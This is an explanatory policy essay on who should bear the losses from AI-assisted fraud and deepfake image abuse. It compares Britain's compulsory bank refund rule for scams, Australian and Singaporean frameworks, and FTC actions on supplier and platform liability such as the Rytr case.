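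Banning tools built to undress people in images would prevent almost no lawful use. A ban on every tool capable of it would cover nearly all modern image generators, and Minnesota's law comes closer to this than its drafters probably intended. The EU bans tools built for the purpose and requires safeguards on the rest. This restricts lawful users much less than the broader ban would, and it reaches the companies that serve the most people. It does almost nothing to stop a determined person with a downloaded model, but neither would either of the other bans unless it forbade open release altogether.

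The EU's approach does little to compensate victims, since fines go to public authorities. Legislators could add strict liability for the narrow case in which a company's model, running on its own servers, undresses a real person in an uploaded photo. Such a company can see the photo, can refuse the request with little effect on lawful users and usually knows which account made it. After paying the victim, the company could try to recover the money from the user, as xAI's suits against its own customers suggest. The company, which has the records and the lawyers, would then bear the expense of tracing the offender and the risk that he cannot pay.

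## Fraud with AI tools: moving the loss to banks and platforms

Most remedies for image-based abuse leave the victim unpaid because the offender can't be found or has no money. Since October 2024, Britain has avoided this problem for one kind of fraud by requiring banks to refund victims, whether or not anyone catches the fraudster.

### What AI adds to a scam

Fraudsters use AI mainly to impersonate people. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, so a caller can sound like a daughter who urgently needs money after a car crash. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. Text generators write fluent emails in many languages and help one person keep up dozens of fake romances.

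It is unclear what share of fraud depends on AI tools. British losses to financial fraud came to £1.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). About £703 million of this was unauthorised, meaning that someone used an account or card without the owner's permission. In most of the rest, someone deceived the victims into making the payments themselves. British banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

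UK Finance sorts its figures by payment route and type of scam, not by the fraudster's tools, so they include no total for AI-assisted fraud. A bank can see that a customer sent £9,000 to a stranger, but it can't tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and the customer may not know either. Frontier Economics thought that AI had probably increased fraud but could not estimate by how much. The evidence on refunds therefore concerns scams in general, but it still applies to AI-assisted ones because a victim's right to a refund does not depend on how the fraudster deceived her.

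### The British refund rule

In 2023, firms that had signed Britain's voluntary code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams, and most other firms refunded 17%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) replaced the code with a compulsory rule on 7 October 2024. Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim if they sent the money between British accounts through Faster Payments, the near-instant system behind most bank transfers. The Bank of England made a similar rule for CHAPS, the system for large transfers.

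A claim has three steps:

1. The victim reports the scam to her own bank within 13 months.
2. Her bank decides whether she qualifies and normally refunds her within five business days. It can keep back up to £100, known as the excess, and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000.
3. The bank that received the money pays her bank half of the refund.

Her bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning or failing to report the scam promptly. It can't use this exception, or charge the excess, if she was vulnerable in a way that materially affected her ability to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, payments for unlawful purposes or ordinary disputes with a seller.

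Suppose a woman hears her son's cloned voice on the phone and sends £9,000 to someone she believes is his solicitor. The table compares her claim with two other hypothetical claims.

| Payment | Refund | Each bank pays | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9,000 to a British account, full excess charged | £8,900 | £4,450 | £100 |
| £120,000 to a British account, no excess charged | £85,000 | About £42,500 | £35,000 |
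| £9,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange | None required | Nothing | £9,000 |

Making the receiving bank pay half was the bigger change, because before the rule the bank that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing. That bank opened the account, and it can see a new customer receive £9,000 from a stranger and empty the account within minutes. Once stolen money reaches the account, the receiving bank is probably the cheapest cost avoider among the parties the law can reach.

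### What changed after October 2024

Frontier Economics estimates that the share of all APP losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) puts the rate at 88%, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. The PSR's rate is higher because it leaves out claims that banks judged to fall outside the rule. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, and banks accepted 301,500 as eligible, so the rate excludes nearly a third of claims. A bank that wrongly treated a scam as a dispute with a seller would therefore raise the reported rate. A PSR press release also gives a rate of 97% for claims within the rule, but doesn't explain how it relates to the 88%.

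Refunds still depend heavily on the victim's bank. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses after the change. Some of the gap comes from poor records and from customers who paid cryptocurrency exchanges, but banks also judge similar cases differently. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. The PSR plans to consult in December 2026 on making decisions more consistent, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

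In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of APP scams on Faster Payments also fell, to about 21% below its 2023 level, equivalent to £73 million a year. Of every £1 million that customers sent, £116 went to scams, down from £181. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

It is harder to say whether the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every bank at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics relied partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. One would expect this if the cost of refunds drove the change, but firms with the worst results in one period often improve in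 the next because some of them were partly unlucky. The banks' own accounts are better evidence. Many told the evaluators that the rule had prompted or sped up new controls, and firms that have to pay for a rule have little reason to overstate its benefits.

The evaluation also missed many investment scams because victims can take 18 months on average to report them. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, so it could not tell whether these scams had fallen.

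Some of the fraud moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses from APP scams that sent personal customers' money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise, it offset about 53% of the £73 million fall. The true share is probably lower, since these scams might have grown anyway. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began in 2023, and the £73 million estimate already includes most of those payments.

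The rule's net benefit depends on this displacement. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves £17 million to £29 million of the £73 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in foreign scams. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from victims to banks without reducing it. It also excludes the distress people avoid when there are fewer scams, so the rule is probably worth having, but its financial gain to society is small so far.

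The banks' total refund bill did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. The effect varied by firm, though, and one firm's yearly refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue. Small payment firms could struggle to pay such bills, and Frontier Economics considered the long-term effect on competition uncertain.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

The main objection to the rule was that people who expect a refund will take less care, a common concern with insurance. The excess and the gross-negligence exception are meant to address it.

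Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Banks refused about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. In the first quarter of 2026, they refused about 1,700 claims, or 2%, on that ground, according to the PSR. False claims by supposed victims made up 0.5% of claims by value.

These refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look. Banks told the evaluators that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so a low refusal rate may partly reflect the difficulty of proving carelessness. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims on this ground and others refused none, and customers' behaviour can't explain so wide a gap. A few firms also suspected that false claims had risen but could not prove it.

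Better evidence against a large rise in carelessness is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, and people can't take risks because of a refund they don't expect. Scam payments also fell, whereas a large rise in carelessness should have increased them. Carelessness could still increase later, as more people learn about refunds. Banks could test whether customers who know about the rule are more likely to ignore a warning before a payment.

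Most victims also have good reason to be careful even if they would be fully refunded. In a PSR survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, and Frontier Economics notes that shame and distress remain after the money is returned.

### Australia and Singapore

A scam usually starts outside the bank, with a call, a text message or an advertisement. Some people interviewed by Frontier Economics argued that the British rule puts the cost on banks while technology and telecoms firms pay nothing. The PSR's managing director, David Geale, wants a "step-change" from those firms, and the PSR promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

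Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, lets the government impose duties on designated industries, starting with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms such as social networks. Companies in these industries must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and the largest fines exceed A$50 million. A victim complains to the company first and can then go to an independent complaints body, which can award compensation if the company failed in its duties. Several companies can share liability for one scam. The government decided against automatic refunds, so a victim gets nothing if the bank, phone company and social network all met their duties.

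Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending an alert for each outgoing payment, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in its own, such as filtering text messages that contain known malicious links, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. Listing the duties in advance makes clear what counts as a failure, so cases are quicker to decide, but companies have little reason to do more than the list requires.

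Singapore's framework covers only phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or another trusted organisation, tricks the victim into entering her login details on a fake website, and uses them to take her money. The woman who sent £9,000 after hearing her son's cloned voice approved the payment herself, so the framework would not cover her loss.

| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
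| Who can have to pay | Both banks | Banks, telecoms companies, digital platforms | Bank first, then telecoms company |
| When they pay | Unless an exception applies | If they broke a duty | If they broke a listed duty |
| The cloned-voice victim gets | £8,900 | Compensation if a company was at fault | Nothing |

The British rule is best for this victim because she does not have to show that anyone made a mistake. The Australian framework is better aimed at prevention because it applies to the social network that showed the advertisement as well as the bank. The two could be combined, so that a bank refunds the victim within days and then recovers part of the money from a platform that had broken its duties.

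### Suppliers and toolmakers in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Britain's refunds for payments that victims authorised. The FTC has instead looked at those who supply fraudsters.

In February 2024 the FTC finalized a rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away the agency's usual way of winning refunds in court, but the FTC can still seek refunds and penalties when a fraudster breaks a specific rule such as this one.

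At the same time, the FTC's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* proposed two extensions. One would ban impersonating individuals, including by cloning a son's voice. The other would make a company liable for supplying goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for illegal impersonation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (2024). The FTC cited a surge in complaints, including some about AI deepfakes. The privacy group EPIC supported supplier liability because suppliers, such as dating sites, often act as gatekeepers.

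The FTC held a hearing in January 2025, days before the change of president, but does not appear to have adopted either extension. The existing rule still targets only the scammers, according to Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* (December 2026).

The agency had meanwhile tested a similar theory on a single company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could, among other things, turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive shoppers, and noted that some had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service for writing reviews.

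A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons: the original complaint had not described a breach of the law, and the ban held back AI innovation. It recognises three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- the supplier writes the deceptive material itself;
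- the product is deceptive by its nature;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. Its customers wrote the reviews, the tool had honest uses such as drafting a genuine review, and nobody had alleged that Rytr knew its users were publishing fakes. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued earlier that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and printers.

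Despite the cancellation, a company that keeps serving a customer after learning that he clones voices for fraud could still be liable, because the third situation is nearly the same test as the 2024 proposal. Such a case would be hard to prove. The FTC faulted its own complaint for not alleging that any of the reviews had been published, but a toolmaker rarely sees what happens to its output. Investigators would have to trace a fraud back from the victim to the tool, which is as hard for a phone call as for an intimate deepfake. Ferguson's comparison fits a general writing assistant much better than a tool whose seller advertises it for deception.

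In September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it might update the impersonation rule to deal with platforms' part in these scams. It is looking at ad optimisation, software that shows advertisements mainly to people likely to respond. The agency wrote that search engines, social networks and marketplaces profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026). It has not yet proposed specific wording for the update.

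In its response, the consumer group Truth in Advertising described searching Google for "passport application". The top sponsored result was a private company with an official-sounding name. The State Department, which issues passports, had also paid for an advertisement, but it appeared lower down. Google therefore earned money from both the agency people wanted and the company listed above it.

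The think tank TechFreedom argues that a platform rule would violate the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for content their users post. Whether it would may depend on what the rule covers. A penalty for carrying a fraudster's advertisement would look much like the liability that the law forbids. A rule against targeting that advertisement at the people most likely to fall for it has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because the platform itself does the targeting, but courts have not settled the question.

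The FTC can treat platforms more strictly than Rytr without contradicting itself. A platform takes the fraudster's money, chooses the audience and can review the advertisement before anyone sees it. Rytr sold a subscription and did not know where the text went. Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, welcomed the cancellation of the Rytr order and later told WSB-TV that technology platforms weren't doing enough about impostor scams.

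### Why refunds are harder for images

The British rule works partly because a refund replaces the stolen money and the bank statement shows the exact loss. In image-based abuse, no payment can undo a neighbour seeing an intimate image, and no equivalent record shows the size of the loss, so a similar rule would need a fixed sum, like statutory damages.

Banks are also unusually good gatekeepers. Nearly every APP scam passes through two regulated firms that have checked their customers' identities, can hold a suspicious payment for a few hours and have the money to pay for mistakes. An intimate deepfake made at home with an open-weight model may involve no such firm.

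In a scam, the victim's own money leaves her account, so her bank can warn her and later refund her. In image-based abuse, even when a bank or card firm is involved, it handles the offender's payment to a nudify service, and the woman in the photo is not a party to that transaction. Payment firms can refuse to serve the site, but she has made no payment for them to refund.

The closest counterpart to bank liability for fraud is strict liability for companies that generate fake nude images of real people on their own servers. Like the bank that holds a fraudster's account, these companies can stop the harm as it happens. But the victim would still have to find out which company made the image, whereas a fraud victim already knows her own bank.

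A compensation fund could get round that problem. Every image service would pay a levy, and any victim could claim a fixed sum without tracing the picture. But a flat levy would give services no incentive to prevent deepfakes. A service charged £10,000 a year would still pay £10,000 if it halved the number of deepfakes its customers make, whereas a British bank that halves the scam money it receives roughly halves its share of the refunds. To encourage prevention, the levy would have to rise with each service's failure rate in regulators' tests.

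Publishing the failure rates would probably not be enough on its own. The PSR began publishing comparisons of banks' fraud and refund records in October 2023, a year before refunds became compulsory. Banks used the tables to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier Economics found little sign that publication changed banks' spending on prevention or customers' choice of bank.
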